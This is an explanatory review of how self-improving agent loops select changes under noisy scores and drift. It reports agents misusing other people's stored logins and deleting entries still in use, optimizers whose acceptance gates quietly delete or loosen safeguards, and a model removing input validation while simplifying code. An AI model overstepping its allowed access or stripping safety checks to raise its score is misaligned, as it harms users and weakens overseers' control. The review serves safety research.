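A small held-out check removes the bias in reported gains. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 generations on 64 items not used in selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-item loop uses to score candidates. The gains reported from the loops were too high by 10.8 points on average, and the check reduced this bias to zero. The root-mean-square error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. However, the average real gain in these runs was 6.2 points, so one check of this size can barely distinguish a typical gain from none. Detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred items.

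A loop can also correct its report without further tests by multiplying each winner's lead by the estimated reliability. This removed nearly all of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points. The shared error shifts all the candidates' scores together, so comparing them can't reveal it.

Held-out tasks also show whether a change is useful beyond the tasks that prompted it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for evolving a harness, 10 for choosing the final version and 34 for testing it. The evolved harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's test score by 1.2 points, left GPT-5.4's unchanged and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 1.4 points. With two attempts at each of the 34 tasks, the test could easily have missed a real gain of 3 or 4 points, but it should have detected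 a large one. Harness loops can do better in other settings, as the gains on held-out tasks in *Self-Harness* show.

Agents' scores also vary from run to run, which no choice of tasks can fix. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran web-browsing agents three times under identical conditions. On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code, an ordinary agent's best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points. With ReasoningBank, a method that lets the agent write notes for later tasks, the difference was 7.8 points. Adding this kind of memory raised the standard deviation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. That count is only suggestive, because three runs give a very rough standard deviation and the two memory methods tested shared the same baseline runs. But the noise is large enough that ReasoningBank's average gain of 1.5 points on the whole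 benchmark can't be distinguished from zero.

A model's score can change between tests even when the model has not. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same 200 maths problems twice, taking its single most likely answer each time. The model appeared to lose 9 problems and gain 6, mainly because the server processed requests in different batches. With 128 answers per problem, it appeared to lose 1 and gain none. In a safety test with 10 prompts, self-training seemed to reduce refusals of harmful requests by 10 points, which would be a single changed answer if each prompt got one answer. The effect vanished with 50 prompts. After three repetitions gave different results, Xu and colleagues concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points.

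### Why a lucky incumbent is hard to beat

Most loops reuse the same test items in every generation, so an incumbent that won by luck keeps its lucky score. Suppose an incumbent with a real accuracy of 60% takes a 20-item test. If it gets the expected 12 items right, a candidate with a real accuracy of 65% has a 60% chance of beating it. If it gets 15 right, that chance falls to 12%. The lucky score also keeps out worse candidates. For a candidate with a real accuracy of 55%, the chance of winning falls from 25% to 2%. These figures assume that the candidate's luck is independent of the incumbent's. In practice, a rewrite shares many answers with its parent, so a lucky score is easier to beat than these figures suggest.

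Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, and their results are consistent with it. When a 16-item loop replaced an incumbent that had itself won on those items, the measured gain was too high by an average of 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points predicted by the model for fresh items. It is less clear that lucky incumbents kept out many good candidates. In exploratory runs, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the test fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20. The share with a clear real improvement fell almost as fast, from 32% to 2.3%, so the proposer seems to have been producing far fewer good candidates by then.

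Drawing new test items in every generation would remove the barrier, but it can make the loop worse. In a comparison on TREC with three runs of each kind, loops with fresh items accepted 33 changes, of which 39% were harmful, and finished with a gain of 14.4 points. Loops with reused items accepted 16 changes, of which 25% were harmful, and finished with a gain of 21.3 points. Three runs are few, and the loops with fresh items also had fewer valid candidates per generation. Still, the result fits the arithmetic above. When most proposals are harmful, a barrier that blocks nearly all of them can help overall, even though it also blocks good candidates.

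### Accepting changes by betting

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a stricter rule based on a betting game. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same problems, and the rule counts only those that exactly one of them solves. The stake starts at 1. Before each counted problem, the player bets half the current stake on the candidate, so the stake is multiplied by 1.5 if the candidate solved it and by 0.5 if the incumbent did. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the problems run out first.

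If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins at most half of these bets. The expected multiplier is then at most (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the game is fair or unfavourable. Such a game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 20 (Ville's inequality). The loop can therefore check the stake after every problem and stop early without raising the risk of a false acceptance above 5%. The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept about five.

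However, the test often misses small improvements. Seven straight wins multiply the stake by about 17 and eight by about 26, so a candidate needs at least eight wins to pass, which is half of a 16-item test, and more if it also loses some. Betting half the stake is also too aggressive for modest improvements. The stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the problems that count, so a candidate that wins 60% will usually fail however long the test is.

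ZayxShawn first tested PACE where one large improvement was available. The starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy on GSM8K by more than 50 points. Each loop scored its proposed changes on 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 showed whether the accepted changes had helped. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, greedy acceptance made 3.4 changes per run, 42% of which brought no improvement on the separate set. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it made 3.0 changes per run, and 30% brought no improvement. PACE accepted the real improvement in all ten runs and nothing else. This was an easy case, though, as a simpler paired test did equally well. When the available gain was 18 points, PACE kept 14 of them and greedy acceptance kept all 18.

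In a second experiment, no real gain was available. The models' answers were sampled randomly, so their scores fluctuated, and greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, 72 to 100% of them false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy this way. PACE made fewer than one change per run, though some of those were also false.

### Do stricter rules help over a whole run?

Hu and Tang did not reproduce this degradation. Their exploratory greedy loops with 16 items had lost 5.4 points on Banking77, but eight new pre-registered runs lost only 0.6 points on average, and four of them lost nothing. The evidence in ZayxShawn is also weaker than the headline suggests, because the 4.9-point loss comes from three runs with a standard deviation of 3.0 (p ≈ 0.1). One of the larger models lost 3.1 ± 7.0 points, and the other lost nothing.

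The stricter rules that Hu and Tang tested did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs either. With 16 items, a threshold calibrated on pilot runs ended 2.1 ± 1.1 points below greedy acceptance, and a rule that chose the winner on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 ± 1.2 points below. An ordinary significance test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below greedy acceptance on TREC with the two models, because it rejected nearly everything.

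Hu and Tang did not include PACE in the pre-registered runs and tested it only on single decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, greedy acceptance lost 0.47 points of accuracy per decision, while PACE accepted almost no changes and gained 0.02. With 128 items, greedy acceptance gained 0.50 points and PACE gained 0.43. In exploratory whole runs with 16 items, a related betting test with an adjustable bet accepted no changes, so it avoided the loss on Banking77 but missed the 15.8 points that greedy loops gained on TREC.

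These results conflict less than they seem to. A strict rule helps when there is little to gain and most apparent gains are noise, but it hurts when the first few rewrites bring large improvements. Reusing items also makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks. Hu and Tang scored each instruction once per item and kept the result, so an incumbent that scored high by luck kept its high score. ZayxShawn sampled the models' answers at random, which may have given candidates more chances to win by luck. In both studies, greedy loops accepted many bad changes. In the pre-registered runs with 16 items, 19 of the 69 accepted changes lowered held-out accuracy.

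### What selection on luck does to safety

A loop that selects mostly on luck exerts little directed pressure on any trait. If the loop in the running example scored its candidates on 16 tasks instead of 100, the reliability of the score would fall from 0.30 to about 0.07. The winner would appear to be 18 points above its generation's average, but its true lead would be 1.2 points. With a genetic correlation of 0.3, the unsafe-action rate would be expected to rise by 2.2 points over ten generations instead of 4.7.

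A reported gain is therefore a poor guide to how far selection has moved a safety trait. In the running example, the rate rises by 0.18 points for each real point of score. If a loop with those values reported a gain of 18.8 points but really gained 1.2, as GEPA did on Banking77, selection would have raised the rate by about 0.2 points. Calculating the rise from the reported gain would give 3.4 points.

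The agent still changes when the score is noisy. In ZayxShawn's second experiment, where no real improvement was possible, greedy acceptance replaced the agent 13 to 21 times per run. Each replacement adopts the whole new version, including any edit to a safeguard that had no effect on the score. The unsafe-action rate can then drift at random or follow any tendency in the proposer's edits. How far it moves depends on the number of replacements, which can be much smaller than the number of generations. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs, greedy loops with 16 items replaced their instruction about twice in 20 generations, and those with 256 items nearly five times.

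## Estimating drift and the proposer's own bias

A loop that ignores its scores and picks each parent at random shows how far a safety trait can move without selection. Because such a loop doesn't select on the unsafe-action rate or anything linked to it, only drift and proposal bias can change that rate.

### Drift with a single parent

The true rates of the candidates in one generation scatter around their parent's rate plus the proposal bias, b. Picking one candidate at random gives

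new rate = parent's rate + b + random step

In the running example, each step has a standard deviation of 2 points. The steps are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation across runs is 2√t points after t generations, or about 6.3 points after ten. If b is zero, the runs still average 10%, but about a third of them end more than 6.3 points from that average.

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random one hardly reduces this drift. With a genetic correlation of 0.3 and a score measured on 100 tasks, the score accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the candidates' unsafe-action rates, so the winner's rate is almost as unpredictable as a random candidate's. Each generation's change is the random step plus the response to selection of 0.47 points.

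| Generations | Response to selection | Drift (standard deviation between runs) | Runs that end below the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 2.0 points | 41% |
| 10 | 4.7 points | 6.3 points | 23% |
| 18 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 16% |
| 70 | 33 points | 16.7 points | 2.5% |

The response to selection grows in proportion to the number of generations, while drift grows only with the square root of that number. The response equals one standard deviation of drift after about 18 generations, and reaches 1.96 standard deviations, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after about 70. In a ten-generation loop, a rise of 4.7 points in one run is weak evidence of selection, because 23% of runs without selection would rise by at least that much.

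These figures assume that the candidates' variance stays constant and that every generation replaces the parent. Rejected proposals slow both the response and the drift. If a loop rejects every second winner, the response takes about 36 generations to equal one standard deviation of drift. With only two replacements, as in Hu and Tang's 16-item loops, the running example would give a response of 0.9 points and drift of 2.8 points.

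The rate also can't fall below zero, but a bell curve with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 6.3 points would put about 6% of runs there. On the logit scale, each step has a standard deviation of 0.22, which grows to 0.70 across runs after ten generations. About two thirds of runs then end between 5% and 18%. Even though the steps favour neither direction on the logit scale, the average rate rises to nearly 12%, because runs that drift up gain more percentage points than runs that drift down lose. A test for bias should therefore compare average logits.

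### Several parents

If a loop keeps several parents, the next generation starts from their weighted average, with each parent weighted by its share of the children, p. When chance alone decides which candidates become parents, the variance of that average is the variance among candidates times the sum of the squared shares. The effective population size, Nₑ, is the reciprocal of that sum:

Nₑ = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …)

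variance of the random step = variance among candidates/Nₑ

*Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (Lynch, 2018) uses the second formula for organisms with one set of genes, which fits copied agents. For organisms with two sets, the divisor is 2Nₑ.

Suppose four parents leave 6, 2, 1 and 1 children. Their shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the squared shares add up to 0.42, and the effective size is 1/0.42, or about 2.4. The formula slightly overstates drift when the parents make up a large part of all the candidates. It understates drift when successful parents tend to have successful children, because a successful parent's share of the grandchildren then tends to be even larger than its share of the children. For an archive, counting each agent's descendants several generations later is safer.

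The average to use for effective size over a whole run is the harmonic mean, in which small values count most. If a loop has an effective size of 10 for nine generations and restarts from its single best agent in one other, the harmonic mean is 5.3, because the restart causes more drift than the other nine generations together.

With an effective size of 5 and a constant standard deviation of 2 points among candidates, drift over ten generations is 2√(10/5), or 2.8 points. But the spread among candidates usually grows, because they differ in what they inherit as well as in their newest edits. If the population starts as identical copies and each edit adds a standard deviation of 2 points, drift in the population's average reaches 5.1 points after ten generations. Lynch notes that in the long run, under neutrality, the variance often grows in proportion to the effective size, so population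 size stops affecting how far the average drifts.

A developer usually deploys one agent rather than an average of the population. Any agent in the tenth generation is the product of ten successive edits, no matter how many parents the loop keeps, so without selection its rate still varies between runs by 6.3 points. Keeping more parents protects against drift only if the developer uses the population to choose a safer agent at the end.

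### The loss of founding lineages

Drift also reduces the number of founders that still have descendants. When a loop copies N agents at random, any two agents have the same parent with probability 1/N. Tracing the ancestry backwards, k separate lineages contain k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the first pair merges after about 2N/(k(k − 1)) generations. Adding up these waiting times from k = N down to k = 2 gives

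generations back to a single common ancestor ≈ 2(N − 1)

Drift takes about 8 generations to reduce a population of 5 to a single founding lineage, and about 38 generations for a population of 20. After ten generations, the smaller population usually descends from one founder, while the larger one still has about four founding lineages. More than half of the total time passes after only two lineages remain.

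Drift also removes variants within a population. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that when models repeatedly copy text at random, the expected share of a rare form stays constant, although the form can vanish for good. If its share is p and the next batch has M places, the probability of immediate loss is (1 − p)^M. In a population of 20 agents, a variant carried by one agent therefore has a 36% chance of disappearing in the next generation. The actual share eventually reaches 0 or 1 while the expected share stays constant, so a variant carried by 5 of the 20 agents has a 25% chance of taking over and a 75% chance of dying out. The same odds apply to a safeguard that has no effect on the score.

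### When chance outweighs selection

The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in 1968 that most changes in genes and proteins spread by drift because they make no difference to survival. In the 1970s Tomoko Ohta extended the argument to changes that make a small difference. Such a change is called *nearly neutral* when the population is small enough for chance to outweigh selection on it. In a population of N copied agents, the boundary is roughly a 1/N difference in the expected number of children. With 20 agents, selection has little effect on a variant that leaves 1% fewer children than average, but it usually removes one that leaves 30% fewer.

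In the running example, the loop can find large improvements, but it accepts or discards edits with a small effect on the score almost at random. The candidates' measured scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, and each of eight equal candidates wins 12.5% of the time. An edit that raises the true score by half a point increases its candidate's chance of winning to about 14%, and one that lowers it by half a point reduces that chance to about 11%. An edit that adds 6 points wins about 38% of the time.

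Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, shows how the balance between chance and a weak preference depends on group size. Tanaka had groups of language models play a game in which they repeatedly name the same object, with no reward or correct answer. In each interaction, a speaker states a label and a listener adds it to a memory of the last ten labels it has seen. Groups tend to agree on one label because each arbitrary choice becomes evidence for the next speaker, a process Tanaka calls memetic drift.

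In games with GPT-4o and the labels "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run in groups of 8. In groups of 800, "Cat" won consistently. Tanaka's model of the game explains the difference with three quantities: the group size N, the strength of the preference h, and α, the fraction by which a listener moves towards each label it hears. Starting from an even split, the favoured label wins with a probability of about

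1/(1 + e^(−Nh/α))

Suppose h is 0.01, so an undecided speaker picks the favoured label 50.25% of the time, and α is 0.5. The favoured label then wins 54% of games in groups of 8 and practically all games in groups of 800. The balance between drift and bias shifts at a group size of about α/h, which is 50 here.

Tanaka tested the drift part of the model by running groups of 2 to 32 copies of GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 with three meaningless labels. Drift per interaction fell roughly as 1/N², as predicted. A round consists of N interactions, so drift per round falls as 1/N, as in the formula for several parents. Tanaka ran only five trials for each group size, so the experiment supports the general trend better than any single value.

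The weak preference comes from the models that produce the labels, and nothing in the game scores those labels. Tanaka describes the preference as selection, but its counterpart in a self-improvement loop would be proposal bias.

### How unevenly language models vary programs

The clearest evidence that language models make some changes far more often than others comes from chains of edits without selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a model to change a small program that steers an agent around a grid, then to change the result, and so on, accepting every valid edit until there were 300. The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. For comparison, another 150 chains used a classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program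 with a randomly generated one.

Gurkan and colleagues counted the distinct programs and distinct structures each chain visited. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details such as turning left instead of right. The classical chains visited about 270 programs and 143 structures on average. The chains edited by the language model visited a median of only about 10 structures, and 87% of them visited fewer than 20. Many settled into short cycles, and some alternated between two programs for most of their length.

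The wording of the instruction had a large and unpredictable effect. Over 30 chains per wording, "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 structures, while "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140. Differences between models were equally large in a smaller comparison of seven models. One chain with Claude Sonnet 4 visited 6 programs with a single structure, and one with GPT-5 Mini in reasoning mode visited 301 programs with 225 structures. That comparison had one chain per model and wording, so it gives only a rough ranking.

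Gurkan and colleagues used programs written in a tiny artificial language and compared the programs' text rather than their behaviour. A proposer in a real loop also reads new failure records each round, which may push it out of a cycle. Still, the result undermines the assumption of constant variance. If the proposer keeps returning to a few forms, its steps partly cancel, and drift levels off instead of growing with √t.

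### Bias as a pull towards a typical level

A constant bias b would eventually push any rate to 0% or 100%. In a more realistic model, the proposer's edits pull a trait towards some typical level. Lynch derives such a pull for biological mutation, where the average change per generation is proportional to the trait's distance from the level that mutation alone would produce.

Suppose a proposer closes a tenth of the gap to an unsafe-action rate of 20% in each generation. An agent that starts at 10% rises by 1 point in the first generation and reaches 16.5% after ten, while an agent that starts at 30% falls to 23.5%. A bias measured on one starting agent may therefore have the wrong sign for another. The pull toward 20% also limits drift. With random steps of 2 points per generation, the standard deviation between runs is 4.3 points after ten generations, compared with 6.3 without the pull,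 and it never exceeds 4.6.

Theory and experiments on learning support this view. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that when each learner in a chain uses Bayesian inference to learn from the previous learner's output, the chain converges to the learners' prior, which is what they expected before seeing any data. In a related experiment, each person learned a mathematical relationship from the previous person's examples. The chains converged on rising straight lines within one to four generations, whatever relationship they started with.

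Language models show a similar pull when they rewrite text. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had six models, all now old, repeatedly rephrase, continue or take inspiration from 20 texts in 50-step chains. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero, so a proposer's bias can favour safety. The pull was stronger when the instructions left more freedom, which suggests that a proposer allowed to rewrite a whole harness will show more bias than one allowed to patch only a single rule.

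Perez and colleagues also measure the pull by fitting a straight line to the final values of many chains against their starting values. If the line has intercept I and slope s, the typical level is I/(1 − s), and 1 − s measures the strength of the pull over the whole chain. For the proposer in the example above, ten generations would give a line of 13 + 0.35 × the starting rate, and 13/0.65 gives the correct level of 20%. The method requires starting agents with clearly different rates.

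### Bias in the security of code

Two studies measured something closer to a safety trait. In one, *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote ten secure programs for ten rounds under four kinds of instruction. Each rewrite became the next input, with no test of whether it was better. The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, and requests for better security led to 38.

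Every program started with no known vulnerabilities, so the count could only rise. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's typical level was above zero, but finding that level would require starting with flawed programs.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran 96 similar chains with GPT-4o. After ten rounds, 43.7% of them had more vulnerabilities than at the start, ranging from 28.6% for requests to improve security to 52.8% for requests to add features. This share is a poor measure of bias, because close to half of the chains would end higher if the count changed at random and rarely ended exactly where it started. The average change is more informative. Chen and colleagues report it for three other models, counting only severe flaws: +0.13 per program for GPT-5-Nano, −0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −0.13 for DeepSeek-V3. For these models, the bias was small and had no consistent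 direction.

A developer therefore can't use a bias estimate from a published study of a different model or instruction. They have to measure the bias in the loop's own proposer while it runs with its usual instruction and feedback.

### Why bias looks like selection

Drift averages out over many runs because its direction varies from run to run, but proposal bias moves every run the same way, as selection does. Suppose 40 runs of the running example show an average rise of 4.7 points. Drift leaves an uncertainty of only 6.3/√40, or 1.0 point, so drift alone is unlikely to explain the rise. But either selection or proposal bias could produce the same average on its own by raising the rate 0.47 points per generation, and more runs would not distinguish the two. A flat average doesn't prove that both are absent either, because a bias towards unsafe edits can cancel selection against them.

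Lynch describes a similar problem in biology. Populations facing the same conditions can end up in different states, some maintained by selection and others by mutation. An observer could mistake the difference for adaptation to two environments.

The Price equation can separate the proposer's bias from selection and drift if the experimenter also tests the rejected candidates. In each generation, the average rate of all eight candidates minus their parent's rate estimates the proposer's bias, and the rest of the change comes from selection and drift. For example, if a rate rises from 10% to 15% over ten generations, and candidates average 0.4 points above their parents while winners average 0.1 points above the candidates, the proposer accounts for 4 of the 5 points. This method works as long as transmission is nearly complete and the safety test is separate from the score.

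With 1,000 safety cases per agent, one ten-generation run estimates the proposer's bias with a standard error of about 0.4 points per generation, nearly as large as the effect of selection in the running example. Ten runs reduce the standard error to about 0.1.

Few experiments keep the records needed to estimate drift and the proposer's bias. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that the studies it covers don't establish how often agents become less safe when no attacker interferes. It recommends fixed safety tests and records of what the loop selected, what it rejected and what was never available. An experimenter who has kept only the winners has to estimate the proposer's bias from separate runs with randomly chosen parents, like those in the neutral condition of *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*.

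## How acceptance rules keep or delete safeguards

A loop can delete a working safeguard without changing the unsafe-action rate if another safeguard prevents the same harm, so an ordinary safety test gives no reason to reject the edit. Whether the loop keeps the deletion then depends on the acceptance gate and on how much the safeguard reduces task success. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) followed such deletions through ten gates.

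### Masked deletions and margin

In AppWorld, one of the study's two test environments, an agent uses simulated apps on a person's behalf and keeps notes with stored logins. Some tasks are traps in which the note for the app the agent needs contains someone else's working login, and the harm is using that login. The starting harness has four safeguards. Every note includes its owner's name, the agent may use a stored login only if it matches the user's own, the agent must check which account it is in after logging in, and a general rule forbids acting on other people's accounts.

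So and colleagues measured misuse for all 16 combinations of these safeguards, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent's model. Seven show the pattern.

| Safeguards left | Trap tasks with misuse |
|---|---|
| All four | 0% |
| Owner names only | 0% |
| Matching rule only | 0.8% |
| Account check and general rule | 5.8% |
| General rule only | 16.7% |
| Account check only | 41.7% |
| None | 69.2% |

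In the study, a harness counts as protected if its misuse rate is at most 5%. Either the owner names or the matching rule is enough to keep misuse within that limit, so deleting one of them from the full harness changes almost nothing, and So and colleagues call such a deletion *masked*. A masked deletion still reduces the harness's *margin*, the smallest number of further deletions that would push misuse above the limit. The full harness has a margin of 2, because removing both the owner names and the matching rule leaves a misuse rate of 5.8%. Removing only one of them lowers the margin to 1. If the limit were 10%, the full harness would have a margin of 3.

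Checking for new harm in the same batch of tasks does little to catch masked deletions. Total harm after a masked deletion is still at most 5%, so the chance of seeing any in four trap tasks is at most 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. Deletions that left the harness protected caused new harm in only 1.6% of trap tasks on average, which lowers the chance to about 6%. Deletions that left the harness unprotected caused new harm in 42% of trap tasks, so four tasks would reveal it about 90% of the time.

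Accepting several edits at once makes the problem worse. *Self-Harness* merges all the edits that pass in a round into the next harness. If one edit removed the owner names and another removed the matching rule, each would pass a harm check on its own, but the merged harness would be unprotected. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) found similar failures without any attacker. Some pairs of updates to different parts of a harness produced unsafe behaviour together, although each was safe and useful by itself.

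### How likely a gate is to accept the deletion

Since a masked deletion adds almost no harm, the gate decides based on task success. The prompt optimizer in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses greedy acceptance, keeping a rewrite if it scores higher than its parent on a small batch of tasks. *Self-Harness* accepts an edit only if it does no worse on either of two task sets and better on at least one. Some gates also count running costs. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* lists one that keeps only edits that improve the balance between tasks solved and tokens used. Under such a rule, the tokens a confirmation step uses count against it, even if the step never causes a task to fail.

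A stricter gate runs a significance test on the tasks that only one of the two versions solves. In an example from *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), five wins and three losses isn't significant, but eight wins and no losses is. The *SAGE* gate also limits how many previously solved tasks an edit may break. An average can hide such losses. In *Beneath the Surface*, all sixteen evolved agents failed every attempt at some tasks that their starting versions had solved at least once. Comparing results task by task reveals lost skills but not the loss of a masked safeguard, because the remaining safeguards keep the harm from appearing on any task.

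The chance that a deletion passes depends on its average gain in task success, the number of tasks in the batch (n), and σ, the standard deviation of the difference between child and parent on a single task. Averaged over the batch, the measured gain has a standard error of σ/√n. Dividing the true gain by that error gives

z = gain × √n/σ

Greedy acceptance requires a measured gain above zero, and a one-sided 5% test requires one at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. The approximate acceptance rates are therefore

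greedy gate: Φ(z)

5% significance test: Φ(z − 1.645)

where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given value. Suppose a safeguard costs 8 points of task success and σ is 0.5. This would happen if the version without the safeguard solved about 17% of tasks that its parent failed, and failed about 9% that its parent solved.

| Tasks in the batch | z | Greedy gate accepts the deletion | 5% test accepts the deletion |
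|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.72 | 76% | 18% |
| 40 | 1.01 | 84% | 26% |
| 120 | 1.75 | 96% | 54% |

A larger batch makes the gate more reliable, including at detecting that the agent completes more tasks without the safeguard. If the safeguard did not reduce task completion, z would be zero and the test would accept its deletion about 5% of the time, whatever the batch size. At a 26% chance of acceptance per attempt, proposing the same deletion in five generations would give a 78% chance that the gate accepts it at least once.

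The formulas are approximate, especially in small batches. A greedy gate rejects ties, which lowers its 84% to about 80%. The exact test is stricter than the bell-curve approximation. If parent and child differ on ten tasks, the child must win nine of them.

### Free safeguards and costly ones

So and colleagues ran 411 loops, usually for eight generations with 40 tasks per decision, about four of them traps. In 393 of the loops, they planted the deletions by proposing, in each generation, to remove one randomly chosen safeguard from those remaining. The gate then accepted or rejected the proposal. These loops show how gates respond to deletions but not how often deployed optimizers propose them.

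In AppWorld, removing a safeguard made little difference to task success (z was never above 1.1). Greedy gates accepted 48% of the deletions and left 5 of 6 harnesses unprotected, four of them with no safeguards. The significance test accepted 4% and left none unprotected. A one-batch version of the *Self-Harness* rule, which compared the two halves of each batch, left 2 of 6 unprotected. The greedy loops' final harnesses solved 36% of new ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the starting harness. Most of the deletions they accepted were therefore drift, like the chance loss of nearly neutral genetic variants from small populations.

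Because the test is cautious, it often rejects useful edits. It accepted an edit that really raised task success by 7.5 points in only 8% of decisions, while greedy acceptance kept it in 96%. *Beneath the Surface* replayed past decisions and also found that stricter gates can discard useful versions. The test doesn't protect a harness indefinitely, either. In a simulation based on earlier calibration runs, So and colleagues estimated a 19% chance that an AppWorld harness is unprotected by generation 64 and a 77% chance by generation 200.

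The planted-deletion loops considered one candidate per generation, whereas the running example has eight. If all eight were exactly as good as their parent and the noise in the nine scores were independent, at least one candidate would outscore the parent in eight generations out of nine, ignoring ties, and a greedy gate would accept a useless edit. Even a test at the 5% significance level would pass at least one of the eight in about a third of generations if the comparisons were independent, so a loop that tests every candidate needs a stricter threshold.

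The second environment, OpsSim, tests safeguards that make tasks harder to finish. The agent clears old entries from a simulated computer service, and its notes include suggested shortcuts that would also delete entries still in use. Under the four safeguards, the agent must stay within the request, ask the owner before deleting, avoid administrator rights unless necessary, and do a dry run before any bulk deletion. It has only three steps per task, so it often runs out if it follows these rules. DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none.

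Here the significance test failed to protect most harnesses. With DeepSeek, 7 of 12 loops lost protection under the test, compared with 11 of 12 under greedy acceptance. For DeepSeek and two other models, asking the owner was the only safeguard that was sufficient by itself, and the test accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete it. A betting test like ZayxShawn's would have the same weakness, because it also checks only whether a gain is real.

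Because a 70-point penalty is extreme, So and colleagues also varied the penalty for one safeguard. They allowed four steps, which removed the penalty for using the safeguards, and then had the owner fail to reply on a chosen share of tasks. The table shows how many loops out of six lost protection (a dash marks settings they did not run).

| Cost of asking the owner | Greedy, 40 tasks | Test, 20 tasks | Test, 40 tasks | Test, 120 tasks |
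|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 | – | 0 | – |
| 3 points | 4 | – | 0 | 5 |
| 8 points | 5 | – | 1 | 5 |
| 15 points | 3 | 0 | 6 | – |
| 32 points | 5 | – | 4 | – |

Counting wins and losses explains most of the pattern. Without the safeguard, the agent almost never failed a task that its parent solved, so passing the test took five wins and no losses (the probability of five wins in a row by chance is 1/32, or about 3%). If the safeguard lowers the score by 15 points, removing it gives about three wins in 20 tasks and six in 40. If it lowers the score by 3 points, removing it gives about one win in 40 tasks and four in 120, and four is close enough to five that an agent without the safeguard can pass by luck over several generations.

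The evidence from the largest batches is weaker than it looks. For each one, So and colleagues drew 120 tasks with repeats from a pool of 60, so the batch had only about 50 different ordinary tasks. If each task had been counted once, 4 of the 10 accepted deletions would have been rejected. The comparison between batches of 20 and 40 tasks doesn't have this problem.

Before running these loops, the researchers predicted that the test's protection would start to weaken at penalties of about 20, 9 and 3 points for the three batch sizes, and the results fit. Across the whole project, 113 of 177 registered predictions held, 49 failed, 9 held in part, and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, only 7 held as stated. None of the misses reversed a claim, but several effects were larger or smaller than predicted, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than their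 size.

### When the proposer writes its own edits

In the remaining 18 loops, a language model rewrote the AppWorld harness freely, with instructions to make it cheaper to run. It loosened checks within safeguards but rarely deleted a whole safeguard. For example, one proposed rewrite required the account check only when the agent was unsure who owned a login. With this as the only safeguard, misuse rose from 38% to 63%, because an agent that has picked up the wrong login often doesn't doubt it. Gates accepted ten edits to safety text in these loops, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points, so the gates accepted them partly because of real gains.

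Chen and colleagues found a similar case in ordinary programming. When asked to simplify some code, a model deleted the function that validated user input. Security scanners reported nothing because the database queries had their own protection. In 96 chains of edits with GPT-5-Nano, rejecting any change that triggered a new scanner warning did not reduce hidden weaknesses. A separate model reviewing the code found that these weaknesses increased in 20.8% of chains with this rule and 12.5% without it, a difference of eight chains that could be chance. They increased in only 2.1% of chains under a fuller system that also located security-critical code and blocked its removal.

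### Harm that appears under another model

Lost safety margin can lead to harm when circumstances change, for instance when an operator moves the harness to a cheaper model without retesting it. So and colleagues took the final harnesses from the DeepSeek loops in AppWorld and ran them with the weaker Qwen3-30B. Among harnesses that were still protected under DeepSeek, those from the significance test misused logins in 0.4% of trap tasks with Qwen3-30B, and those from the other gates did so in 30%. In one loop, the gate had checked every trap task in its batches and accepted three deletions without detecting new harm. The resulting harness had a misuse rate of 2.5% with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B.

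A safeguard that is redundant for one model may be essential for another. DeepSeek is safe with either the owner names or the matching rule, but Qwen3-30B depends mainly on the names. Harnesses that kept the names and at least one other safeguard had 2 cases of misuse in 200 runs. Those that kept only the names had 9 cases in 40 runs, and those without the names had 89 in 200.

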